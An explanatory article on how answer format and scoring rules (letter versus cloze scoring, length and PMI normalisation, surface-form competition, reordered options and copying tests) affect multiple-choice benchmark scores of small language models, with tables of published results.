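# How answer format and scoring make small language models look less capable than they are

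## How a language model's test answers are scored

Small language models are language models with roughly 100 million to 8 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Researchers compare them largely by multiple-choice tests, since questions with four fixed options look easy to mark. On some of these tests, the smaller models score close to chance. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such testing, that weaker models often score near random on MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects. A low score can reflect missing knowledge or reasoning, but it can also result from how the test is run. An evaluator has to put each question into written form, run the model on it and convert the output into a choice, and any of these steps can cause an answer that was at least partly right to be marked wrong. The score alone doesn't show how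 much each cause contributed.

The score expected from guessing, the *chance level*, depends on the number of options: 50% for a yes-or-no question, 25% for four options. Scores near chance are hard to distinguish from guessing. On a test of 500 four-option questions, a pure guesser will score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of attempts. To put different tests on one scale, evaluators sometimes convert a score y into (y − b)/(1 − b), where b is the chance level. A score of 40% on a four-option test then becomes 0.20, a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of this scale with others. That version counts any score below chance as 0, which discards the information in those scores.

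### Tokens, log-probabilities and two kinds of model

A language model handles text as *tokens*, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "iron" is often a single token, usually together with the space before it, while a rarer word may take several. Given some text, the model computes only the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a short note from the research group behind a widely used testing program, points out that this allows several ways of scoring an answer longer than one token.

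The starting point is the same in all of them. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so software adds logarithms instead. A *log-probability* is 0 for a certainty, about −0.69 for an even chance and about −4.6 for one chance in a hundred; the closer to zero, the more probable the text. For an option a with tokens t₁ to tₙ, after a question q, the sum is

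L(a) = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A *base model* has learnt only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests. Given a bare question, a base model may continue with an answer or with another question, since exam papers contain both. To make the task clear, evaluators usually give base models a *few-shot prompt*, which shows several solved examples before the real question. Across 26 base models of 2 billion parameters each, Qian and colleagues found that prompts with five examples beat prompts with none in 70% of paired comparisons. They counted a setup as better if its scores rose more steadily over training, were further above chance or ranked the models more consistently.

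### One question, three ways to obtain an answer

Gu and colleagues illustrate the formats with a school science question about what Earth's core is mainly made of. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the right answer is iron, option B.

In *letter scoring*, the prompt contains the question, the four options on lines that begin with A, B, C and D, and then the word "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives the four letters as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. If the probabilities were 0.20, 0.34, 0.31 and 0.05 (invented numbers), the answer would be B, and the remaining 0.10 on other tokens would not matter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argue for this format because the model can compare all the options, it only has to run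 once, and its scores need no correction for answer length. However, the format also requires *symbol binding*, the skill of linking the content of an option, such as "iron", to the letter that stands for it in this particular prompt. A model can favour iron (option B) over basalt (option A) and still give the letter A more probability than B.

*Cloze scoring* omits the option letters. The prompt holds only the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator places " basalt", " iron", " magma" and " quartz" after it in turn, computing a log-probability for each. The best-scoring text counts as the model's answer. Gu and colleagues trace the format to the evaluation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, where it gave much better results than lettered options. It suits a base model, which was trained to continue text. But the model doesn't see the other options, so one such as "none of the above" makes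 no sense. The score also depends on how ordinary the text is as English, as well as on how well it answers the question. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question asking which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, where the archaic wording of the right line may lower its probability however well the model knows the play. Some evaluators use a hybrid, which lists the options without letters and then scores their full texts.

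The remaining way to score a model is to let it write out its answer. Under *greedy decoding*, the model produces the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Under sampling, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the answers vary. A rule or a second model then picks the final answer out of the text, a step called *answer extraction*. If a model asked about Earth's core writes that the core is mostly iron with some nickel, as it might, a rule that searches for a letter after the words "the answer is" would find no answer to score.

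Evaluators often have to score generated text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, ranks options by log-probability for models with public weights but uses generated answers for closed models, whose probabilities are not accessible. Comparing the two groups therefore also compares two scoring methods. Writing longer answers does not help every model either. Gu and colleagues report that prompts for step-by-step reasoning raised MMLU scores for instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but tended to lower them slightly for base models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

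### Four rules for a cloze score

In cloze scoring, L(a) tends to fall as an answer gets longer, because each added token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Evaluators must therefore also decide how to handle this bias. The usual remedies, called *normalisation*, adjust for an option's length or for how common its text is.

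The rules can disagree when "magma" in the question is replaced with a longer wording, " molten volcanic rock", and compared with " iron". In this example, where all the numbers are invented, " iron" is one token with a log-probability of −4.0. The longer option is three tokens with log-probabilities of −6.5, −3.7 and −0.3, which add up to −10.5. The last is close to zero because few words other than " rock" are likely after " molten volcanic". The options have 5 and 21 characters, including the leading space, as Gu and colleagues count it. One rule also needs L₀(a), the option's log-probability after a bare "Answer:" with no question before it, which is −9.0 for " iron" and −13.0 for the longer option.

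| Rule | Formula | " iron" | " molten volcanic rock" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | L(a) | −4.0 | −10.5 | iron |
| Per token | L(a) / number of tokens | −4.0 | −3.5 | molten volcanic rock |
| Per character | L(a) / number of characters | −0.80 | −0.50 | molten volcanic rock |
| PMI | L(a) − L₀(a) | +5.0 | +2.5 | iron |

The model is the same in every row, and so are its probabilities. Under both length rules it gets the question wrong.

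Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of an option. In this example, the increase is about 150-fold for " iron" and 12-fold for the longer text. Unlike the length rules, PMI requires a second run of the model for each option.

Dividing by length corrects only crudely for length bias. The highly predictable token " rock" raises the longer option's average without telling us anything about Earth's core. *Mitigating Label Length Bias* describes this more generally, finding that averaging favours frequent or predictable wordings whatever the input. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found across several benchmarks that raw scores tend to penalise longer answers and that dividing by length often over-corrects in their favour. He proposes a rule with an explicit prior over answer length, which showed less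 length bias than either method.

Real scores move as much as the invented ones. Gu and colleagues applied all four rules to Pythia-1B, a base model of about 1 billion parameters, with these results in per cent:

| Test | Chance | Raw | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 20.2 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 40.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
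| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 39.2 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 60.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 50 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.0 |

On OpenBookQA, changing the scoring rule raises the model's score from below chance to well above it, but the same change lowers its scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA. In the BoolQ row, the per-character score is higher than the raw score only because "yes" has one more letter than "no", so dividing by length favours "yes". Gu and colleagues call this an accidental side effect and use the raw score.

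The 20.2% is lower than the 25% or so that random guessing should score, and an earlier experiment suggests why. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) ran OpenBookQA on a GPT-3 model of 2.7 billion parameters. When they removed the question and ranked only the options, the most probable text was the right answer just 10.0% of the time. The wrong options in this test therefore tend to be more ordinary text than the right ones, and any rule that rewards ordinary text pushes a model's score below chance. With the question restored, the raw rule gave 17.2%, the per-token rule 27.2% and PMI 42.8%. Most of that rise probably reflects knowledge that the raw rule had hidden, but some of it may arise because a rule that marks down common text has an advantage on this test.

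No scoring rule is neutral, and choosing the one that yields the highest score assumes that the highest score is the most accurate. Gu and colleagues choose a rule for each test partly by which one scored best across 15 models, though they also give other reasons, such as the unusual wording of OpenBookQA's answers. Qian and colleagues object that accuracy doesn't show whether a setup gives a good signal. By their criteria, PMI on 2-billion-parameter models did well at separating the best model from chance but badly at producing scores that rise steadily with training, as one would expect if the scores measured knowledge. In one of Qian and colleagues' comparisons, the same six models ranked in largely reverse order under two plausible setups that differed in format, rule and several other settings.

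### Surface-form competition

Cloze scores have another problem besides length and commonness. A model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, and many continuations mean the same thing. After the question about Earth's core, " iron" shares probability with " Iron", " mostly iron" and " an iron-nickel alloy", which are all correct but not on the list. Holtzman and colleagues named this *surface-form competition*. Their main example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water and offers a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put a great deal of probability on "bathtub", which is right but not an option, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" when the right answer is written as "U.S. of A."

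The researchers used PMI to correct for this. A rare wording has a low probability with or without the question, so subtracting one log probability from the other cancels much of the handicap. To measure the probability without the question, they used a short phrase suited to each test instead of the bare "Answer:". They checked their diagnosis by reversing the scoring on COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They computed the probability of the event given each option, so the scored text was the same for both options and competition from other wordings could not favour either one. All the scoring methods did well this way, which supports the view that competition between wordings had caused much of the difference between them.

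Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derived a bound that shows when this competition cannot change an answer. Unlisted synonyms can hold at most 1 minus the sum of the listed options' probabilities. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, reassigning it cannot change the winner. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the answer is safe. The bound does not rule out a change in the invented " iron" example above. A log-probability of −4.0 is a probability of about 0.018, and about 98% of the model's probability lies outside the two options compared, which is far more than the gap between them.

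Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. With instruction-tuned models and only two solved examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that surface-form competition could have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three tests. But listing the options did not always raise accuracy, and it could substantially lower the accuracy of GPT-3 curie, a base model of about 6.7 billion parameters. PMI scoring raised accuracy when the options were absent from the prompt, but generally lowered it for models that benefit from seeing them. PMI also distorts scores by penalizing answers that suit many questions, since these have a high probability even before the question is considered. Surface-form competition can therefore make cloze scoring understate a model's ability, but a gain in accuracy under PMI does not by itself prove that competition was the cause.

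### Where a wrong mark comes from

A model can get the Earth's core question wrong for several reasons. It may lack information that favours iron or be unable to reason its way to that answer, in which case the mark is fair. It may favour iron but fail at symbol binding and output A. Under cloze scoring, the rule may have scored a longer or more ordinary text higher than "iron". Or the model may have written "iron" in a sentence that the extraction program could not parse.

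Answers marked correct can also be misleading. A model with a *position preference*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place or letter, earns a point whenever the correct answer is in that position. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four letters, a model that always outputs B scores exactly 25%, the same as one that guesses, even if it would have ranked the correct text first on every question under cloze scoring. Telling these two models apart requires a second measurement on the same questions, with one step of the scoring changed and the rest held fixed.

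## The same questions scored by letter and by answer text

The most direct second measurement is to give one model the same questions twice, once with lettered options and once in cloze form. Robinson and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022, using GPT-3 and two models that OpenAI built by training it further: Codex, on computer code, and Instruct, to follow requests. All three are far larger than the small models discussed here. Each prompt included five solved examples. The table gives the best score from three cloze rules, then the letter score, both in per cent.

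| Test | GPT-3: cloze / letter | Instruct: cloze / letter | Codex: cloze / letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.4 / 41.4 | 58.4 / 77.4 | 65.6 / 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 76.4 / 70.8 | 82.4 / 97.6 | 84.0 / 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 / 50.2 | 66.8 / 89.6 | 67.0 / 89.2 |

The *format gap* is the letter score minus the cloze score. On OpenBookQA it was −16.0 points for GPT-3 and +17.4 for Codex. Codex started from GPT-3's weights, and its further training used only Python files, which were unlikely to teach elementary science. Its cloze score was 8.2 points higher than GPT-3's, but its letter score was 41.6 points higher. Most of the increase in letter score probably came from handling lettered options better. Codex also gave the same answer far more often than GPT-3 when the options were reordered.

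Robinson and colleagues then ran Codex on 20 datasets. With several solved examples in the prompt, letter scoring beat cloze scoring by 9.7 points on average. The advantage of letters is more convincing because they had used the test results to pick the best cloze rule for each dataset, which favoured cloze scoring. They concluded that cloze testing had led researchers to underestimate language models. That was right for a model as skilled with lettered options as Codex, but switching to letters makes many small models look less capable.

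### Fifteen base models on ten tests

Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in both formats on ten multiple-choice tests. For each test, every prompt included the same five examples, chosen so that the correct letters were reasonably balanced. The next table lists the 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from weakest to strongest overall, with format gaps calculated from the published scores. ARC-Challenge is a set of hard school science questions.

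| Model | ARC-Challenge: letter / cloze | Gap | MMLU: letter / cloze | Gap | HellaSwag gap | Mean gap, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 / 31.4 | −7.3 | 26.5 / 31.1 | −4.6 | −24.4 | −15.2 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.3 / 38.6 | −13.3 | 26.6 / 33.4 | −6.8 | −40.6 | −22.9 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.4 / 38.1 | −11.7 | 26.2 / 33.6 | −7.4 | −34.6 | −21.2 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 / 44.6 | −18.0 | 25.4 / 37.7 | −12.3 | −41.8 | −24.5 |
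| RPJ-INCITE-7B | 28.1 / 45.3 | −17.2 | 29.0 / 40.1 | −11.1 | −49.3 | −27.6 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 / 47.3 | +3.3 | 40.4 / 37.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | −5.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 / 46.4 | −19.2 | 28.3 / 40.5 | −12.2 | −53.1 | −28.7 |
| MPT-7B | 27.9 / 45.7 | −17.8 | 30.0 / 40.6 | −10.6 | −53.2 | −31.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 / 49.7 | −22.5 | 28.0 / 42.1 | −14.1 | −51.3 | −33.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 / 54.2 | −1.6 | 46.2 / 44.4 | +1.8 | −37.5 | −13.2 |
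| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 / 51.2 | +15.7 | 54.4 / 42.4 | +12.0 | −30.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 / 57.1 | +22.2 | 66.6 / 51.1 | +15.5 | −18.0 | +3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 / 59.6 | +19.0 | 64.0 / 50.3 | +13.7 | −11.5 | +2.9 |

On ARC-Challenge, eight of these models scored between 24.1% and 28.1% by letter. Random guessing on a test of that length would score between about 22.5% and 27.5% in 95% of attempts, so six of the eight scores are indistinguishable from guessing and the other two are just above that range. The same eight models scored between 31.4% and 49.7% by cloze. Across all ten tests, where guessing would average about 33%, they averaged 32% to 37% by letter and 49% to 67% by cloze.

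The letter scores of these eight models hardly vary, so their format gaps mostly reflect how well each does by cloze. Falcon-7B has the best cloze average of the eight and therefore loses the most when scored by letter. On ARC-Easy, it scored 80.6% by cloze and 25.3% by letter, the widest gap in the comparison. An evaluator with only the letter scores could not tell Pythia-1B from Falcon-7B. Small changes in wording do not produce differences of this size. Gu and colleagues ran five models on three tests with slightly reworded prompts and some of the examples swapped, and the average over the variants stayed within 1.4 points of the original score.

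For large models, cloze scoring understates ability instead. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letter and 69.0% by cloze, so its error rate was nearly five times as high under cloze. The three strongest small models in the table also scored 16 to 22 points higher on ARC-Challenge by letter than by cloze.

Which format suits a model depends on more than its size. On MMLU, StableLM2-1.6B led Falcon-7B by 12.4 points when both answered by letter but trailed it by 5.0 when both were scored by cloze. Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest of 40 models in an extended version of the comparison, scored 45.3% on MMLU by letter, higher than Falcon-7B in either format. OLMo-7B and the later OLMo-7B-0424 are the same size but were trained differently. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-7B-0424 scored 39.7 points higher than OLMo-7B by letter but only 4.8 points higher by cloze.

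Which format gives the higher score depends on the test as well as the model. Every model in the table did better by cloze on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, and on WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a blank. This includes the three models that did far better by letter on ARC-Challenge. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because, in cloze form, these tests require what a base model is trained to do, which is to find the most natural way to continue a text.

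### Newer models and the effect of solved examples

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines this dependence on the test in 22 newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 24 billion parameters. They include base and instruction-tuned versions. The table gives their average scores, in per cent, with no solved examples in the prompt. The tests are ordered from the one that most favours letters to the one that most favours cloze.

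| Test | Letter | Cloze | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

Some larger models also had near-chance letter scores on HellaSwag. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.2% by letter and 78.5% by cloze, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral base model also scored 25.2% by letter.

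Lee and colleagues attribute the split to the tasks, arguing that questions that call for comparing options favour letters and passages that call for a continuation favour cloze. However, their two formats also differ in how the prompt is worded. The lettered prompt for a science question ends with "Answer:", while the cloze prompt is the bare question, which gives a base model little sign that an answer should come next. Adding one solved example, which supplies that sign, raised the cloze score of Qwen3-8B-Base on CommonsenseQA from 31.1% to 70.8%, while its letter score fell from 85.9% to 84.8%. Most of that model's original 55-point gap therefore came from the missing cue. The scoring rule for cloze may also have widened the gap. Lee and colleagues divided log-probabilities by the number of tokens, but on OpenBookQA, Gu and colleagues got higher scores from PMI than from that rule with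 all 15 of their models, by about 10 points on average. PMI might therefore have removed about a third of the 29.6-point gap on that test.

A solved example can also rescue the letter score on a continuation task. With one example, Qwen3-8B-Base went from 29.2% to 84.5% by letter on HellaSwag and overtook its own cloze score of 76.4%. For a model of this strength, HellaSwag is not inherently a cloze task. The smallest models gained less, as their scores with no examples and with ten make clear (in per cent, letter / cloze):

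| Model | MMLU, none | MMLU, ten | HellaSwag, none | HellaSwag, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 51.3 / 33.6 | 54.7 / 38.8 | 29.7 / 50.7 | 42.7 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 43.0 / 31.0 | 49.5 / 34.2 | 25.8 / 45.1 | 41.8 / 44.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.3 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 38.0 | 25.1 / 62.7 | 25.7 / 63.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.8 / 35.1 | 47.4 / 37.6 | 25.2 / 59.8 | 35.2 / 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 62.9 / 37.1 | 65.4 / 45.9 | 29.0 / 63.2 | 58.6 / 64.1 |
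| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.1 / 35.0 | 62.1 / 43.4 | 25.1 / 57.6 | 61.0 / 57.8 |

Ten examples nearly closed the HellaSwag gap for three of the four Qwen models, but an 8.7-point gap remained for the fourth, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Llama-3.2-1B stayed at chance on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande when scored by letter, however many examples it was given.

On the question tests, adding examples made Llama-3.2-1B worse at answering by letter. Its letter score on ARC-Easy fell from 67.4% with no examples to 37.9% with ten, while its cloze score rose from 55.0% to 70.0%. The letter score went from 12 points above the cloze score to 32 points below it. The instruction-tuned version hardly changed, scoring 75.3% by letter with no examples and 74.3% with ten. An evaluator who tested Llama-3.2-1B only with ten examples could mistake its low letter score for a lack of knowledge.

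Lee and colleagues also tried to pick the better format for each question. They first trained a small classifier on labels based on the question's form, which assigned sentence completions to cloze and requests for a comparison to letters. Following its choices lowered scores on nearly every test, by 17 points on average on OpenBookQA, compared with using whichever single format did better on that test. The type of task therefore explains which format works better on a whole test, but not on an individual question.

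Results look much better with a second classifier, which was trained on each model's own successes and failures. Llama-3.2-1B rose from its cloze score of 76.7% to 88.4% on PIQA, and from 62.7% to 71.8% on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues attribute such gains to ability that a single format had hidden. But their classifier receives the position of the correct answer along with the question, which could raise the score even if the model has no hidden ability. Suppose that a model always gives the letter A when asked for a letter. The classifier can then choose letter scoring whenever the correct answer is A, so that the model is always right on those questions, and cloze scoring otherwise. On PIQA, where Llama-3.2-1B was right 49.1% of the time by letter, that would yield 0.491 + 0.509 × 0.767, or 88.1%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72.1%. Both are within half a point of the reported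 scores. The match does not prove that this happened, but the gains are weak evidence of hidden ability until someone repeats the experiment without giving the classifier the answer.

### What a cloze score above chance is evidence of

Gu and colleagues regard cloze scoring as a useful measure of what a model knows before it has learnt to answer by letter. However, an above-chance cloze score on a set of questions doesn't show that the model knows the answer to any particular one. If Falcon-7B knew some of the ARC-Challenge answers and guessed the rest, its score of 49.7% would mean that it knew about a third of them. By the same calculation, Pythia-1B would know about 8% of the MMLU answers.

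For the weakest models, the result can also depend on the scoring rule. Pythia-1B scored 31.4% on ARC-Challenge with PMI but 26.1% with raw log-probabilities, which random guessing could easily match. Falcon-7B stayed well above guessing under all four rules, scoring between 41.6% and 49.7%.

A more basic problem is that cloze scoring can reward familiar wording. Robinson and colleagues tested this by altering the answer texts without changing their meaning. They randomly changed the case of letters in one version and added stray spaces in and around words in another. Averaged over three tests and three cloze rules, Codex's cloze scores fell by 12.4 points with the random case and 10.3 with the extra spaces, while its letter scores fell by only 1.3 and 0.5 points. Codex could evidently still read the altered answers, but their probability as text had changed.

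Wording can also help a model pick the right answer without knowing it. One HellaSwag item describes people playing paintball after a helicopter ride, and one of its four endings includes the phrase "while the helicopter drone who am looking on". A model can rank that ending low for its grammar alone. MMLU has an algebra question whose options are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with 1 as the correct answer. A model that gave 1 the highest probability after "Answer:", whatever the question, would get it right. A cloze score should therefore be compared with the score that the same rule gives with the question removed, which may be above or below chance. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment on OpenBookQA, it was far below chance. On a test whose right answers are more ordinary text than the wrong ones, some of the score above 25% would require no knowledge.

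Two of the tests give reason to think that wording does not fully explain the cloze scores. In WinoGrande's cloze form, the scored text is the same for both options, so neither can gain from having a more ordinary ending. The model reads that John moved a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, then either "The garage" or "The backyard", and the evaluator compares the probability of " is small." after each. Falcon-7B still scored 71.3% by cloze, against 49.0% by letter, and TinyLlama-1.1B scored 60.1%, against 50.0%. Pythia-1B's 52.7% could have come from guessing. ARC-Challenge includes only questions that simple programs based on text retrieval and on words that often occur together had answered wrongly, so a model that relied only on such associations should do poorly on it. ARC-Easy was not filtered this way, so Falcon-7B's 80.6% there may owe more to association than its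 49.7% on ARC-Challenge.

Cloze scoring can also make a model look worse. Hiding the list of options causes problems on ordinary questions as well as on those that offer "none of the above". One OpenBookQA question is "Poison causes harm to which of the following?", and the options are a tree, a robot, a house and a car. Without the list, a model may reasonably put most of its probability on people or animals. The correct option is also printed as "a Tree", with the kind of capital letter that lowered Codex's cloze scores. A model that has learned that poison kills trees could miss this question by cloze and get it right by letter. Problems like these probably lowered Llama3-70B's 69.0% score on ARC-Challenge, and they may lower small models' cloze scores too.

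A cloze score well above its proper baseline is good evidence that a model has information bearing on the answers, but weaker evidence that it could use this information to choose from a list. If a test is meant to predict how a model will behave when a user gives it a list of options, the letter score may be the relevant one, even when it is at chance.

### Reporting the better of two scores

Gu and colleagues' standard requires evaluators to run both formats and report the higher score for each model on each test. The eight small models that scored near chance by letter keep their cloze scores on almost every test, so developers can tell them apart, and the limits of cloze do not lower the stronger models' reported scores. Reporting the higher score also gives some protection against position preference, because the cloze score does not depend on the order of the options and will usually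 replace a letter score near chance.

But the higher of two scores is biased upwards. Each score contains some luck from the particular questions in the test, and choosing the higher one tends to choose the luckier one. Suppose that a model's true ability is the same in both formats, that each measured score has a standard error of s, and that the two errors have a correlation of r. The expected excess of the higher score is then approximately

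s × √((1 − r) / π)

For a score near 50% on the 500 questions of OpenBookQA, s is about 2.2 points, and the excess is about 1.3 points if the errors are independent. The errors will usually be positively correlated because both formats use the same questions, and this makes the excess smaller, for example 0.9 points when r is 0.5. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the excess is at most about a quarter of a point. Averaging over several tests does not remove the bias, because it is upward on each of them.

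A one-point bias cannot explain Falcon-7B's 22.5-point gap on ARC-Challenge, and when one format is so clearly better, the rule will choose it regardless of luck. The bias matters when the two scores are close. On BoolQ, Pythia-1B scored 56.8% by letter and 56.6% by cloze, a difference of two questions in a thousand, and the standard reports 56.8%. The bias also matters near chance, because a model that guessed independently in both formats on 500 four-option questions would have an expected reported score of about 26%. Evaluators should therefore not compare the higher score with 25%. They can avoid most of the bias by choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

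The rule also makes scores harder to interpret when two models end up in different formats. On MMLU, it gives StableLM2-1.6B 40.4% by letter and Falcon-7B 42.1% by cloze. The scores are close, but only the first depends on the ability to use option letters. Comparisons between versions of a model have the same problem. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-7B's reported score is 46.4% by cloze and OLMo-7B-0424's is 66.9% by letter, a gain of 20.5 points. When both are scored by cloze, the gain is only 4.8 points. The rest may come from the later model's new skill with letters, from knowledge that cloze scoring misses, or from both. Gu and colleagues mark which scores come from letters and publish both sets in full, so readers can make this check, which they couldn't do with a leaderboard that printed only the higher score.

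A model may be able to do better than the higher of its two scores. Gu and colleagues report 38.2% for Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, which is its cloze score with five examples. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 42.3% by letter with no examples.

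## Reordered options and copying tasks as tests of symbol binding

The format gap shows that lettered options lower many small models' scores, but not how. Falcon-7B may rank the options badly when they appear side by side, or it may rank the right text highest but output the wrong letter. Researchers have tested for the second problem by reordering the options and checking whether the model's choice moves with the text, or by putting the answer in the prompt so that a wrong letter can't come from missing knowledge.

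### Reordering the options

Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and the model's most probable letter was A. When they put French beans first and pizza last, the most probable letter was still A, so the model's answer had changed from pizza to French beans.

They defined the *Proportion of Plurality Agreement* (PPA) to compare models on this. An evaluator can list n options in n! orders, or 24 orders for four options. The model answers the question once in each order, and the evaluator converts each letter the model chose back into the text beside it. PPA is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent text. A test's PPA is the average over its questions.

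On the question about Earth's core, a hypothetical model that chooses iron in 15 of the 24 orders, magma in 5, basalt in 3 and quartz in 1 has a PPA of 15/24, or 62.5%. If it chose magma in all 24, its PPA would be 100% even though every answer was wrong. PPA measures only how consistently a model chooses the same answer, so a model that knows nothing about a subject can still score highly.

A model that always outputs A has a PPA of 25%, because each answer text is labeled A in 6 of the 24 orders. No model can score lower, since the most frequently chosen of four texts must get at least a quarter of the choices. Robinson and colleagues call 25% the random baseline, but a model that chose at random in each order would score about 36%, because its most frequently chosen text would be picked an average of 8.6 times out of 24. A PPA near 25% therefore suggests that a model sticks to one letter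 or position rather than choosing at random.

Robinson and colleagues measured PPA on 100 OpenBookQA questions in 2022. GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), CodeParrot (a version of GPT-2 trained further on code) and Instruct Curie (a smaller version of OpenAI's Instruct model) all scored close to 25%. Codex and the full-sized Instruct were far more consistent. GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two, but higher than the larger Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised PPA across the models.

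A low PPA does not prove that a model cannot bind letters to texts. A model that binds perfectly but cannot tell which option is right will give all four letters nearly equal probabilities, so a slight position preference will decide its answer in every order. GPT-2 probably couldn't answer many of the OpenBookQA questions, which may explain some of its inconsistency. To rule out this explanation, an evaluator needs questions that the model can certainly answer.

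### Putting the answer in the prompt

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of such questions called Copying Colors from Context, or Colors. A typical question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the options yellow, grey, blue and pink. The wrong options are random picks from the other colours in the set. The model only has to find the colour in the prompt and output the letter of the matching option.

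The test has 105 questions, and each prompt starts with three solved examples. Every question appears four times, with the right colour in a different position each time, so a model that always outputs the same letter scores exactly 25%. This takes four runs per question, compared with 24 for PPA. Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced the letters A to D with the digits 1 to 4 and with the letters Q, Z, R and X. For each model, they reported the lowest of its three average scores.

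Wiegreffe and colleagues tested ten models from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. When asked for the colour itself, every model scored 100%, including Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Olmo 1B. When asked for the colour's symbol, most but not all models could do the task with all three sets of symbols. Since every model could copy the colour, the researchers attribute these failures to the multiple-choice format.

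Their results for some older models, on a version with only two options, show the failures in more detail. The table gives the percentage accuracy when the right answer was A and when it was B. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

| Model | Colors: A / B | HellaSwag: A / B | MMLU: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, base | 97 / 52 | 85 / 22 | 19 / 88 |
| Olmo-7B, fine-tuned | 100 / 99 | 83 / 84 | 72 / 69 |
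| Olmo-v1.7-7B, after 350 billion tokens | 1 / 100 | 85 / 20 | 71 / 32 |
| Olmo-v1.7-7B, after 1 trillion tokens | 100 / 98 | 70 / 41 | 60 / 64 |
| Olmo-v1.7-7B, final base | 99 / 99 | 100 / 6 | 88 / 47 |
| Llama2-7B, base | 100 / 97 | 92 / 27 | 78 / 54 |
| Llama2-7B, chat | 98 / 92 | 52 / 93 | 58 / 78 |

After 350 billion tokens of training, Olmo-v1.7-7B answered B to almost every Colors question. Its choices were almost perfectly predictable, even though its average of 51% looks like guessing. The model could probably find the colour in the prompt, since the far smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B copied it every time. The Olmo-7B base model did better, but it still chose A about half the time when the right answer was B.

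The preferred letter also changes from test to test. The Olmo-7B base model favoured A on HellaSwag and B on MMLU. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's preference once and subtract it on every test. Further training can change the preference too. On HellaSwag, the base version of Llama2-7B favoured A and the chat version favoured B.

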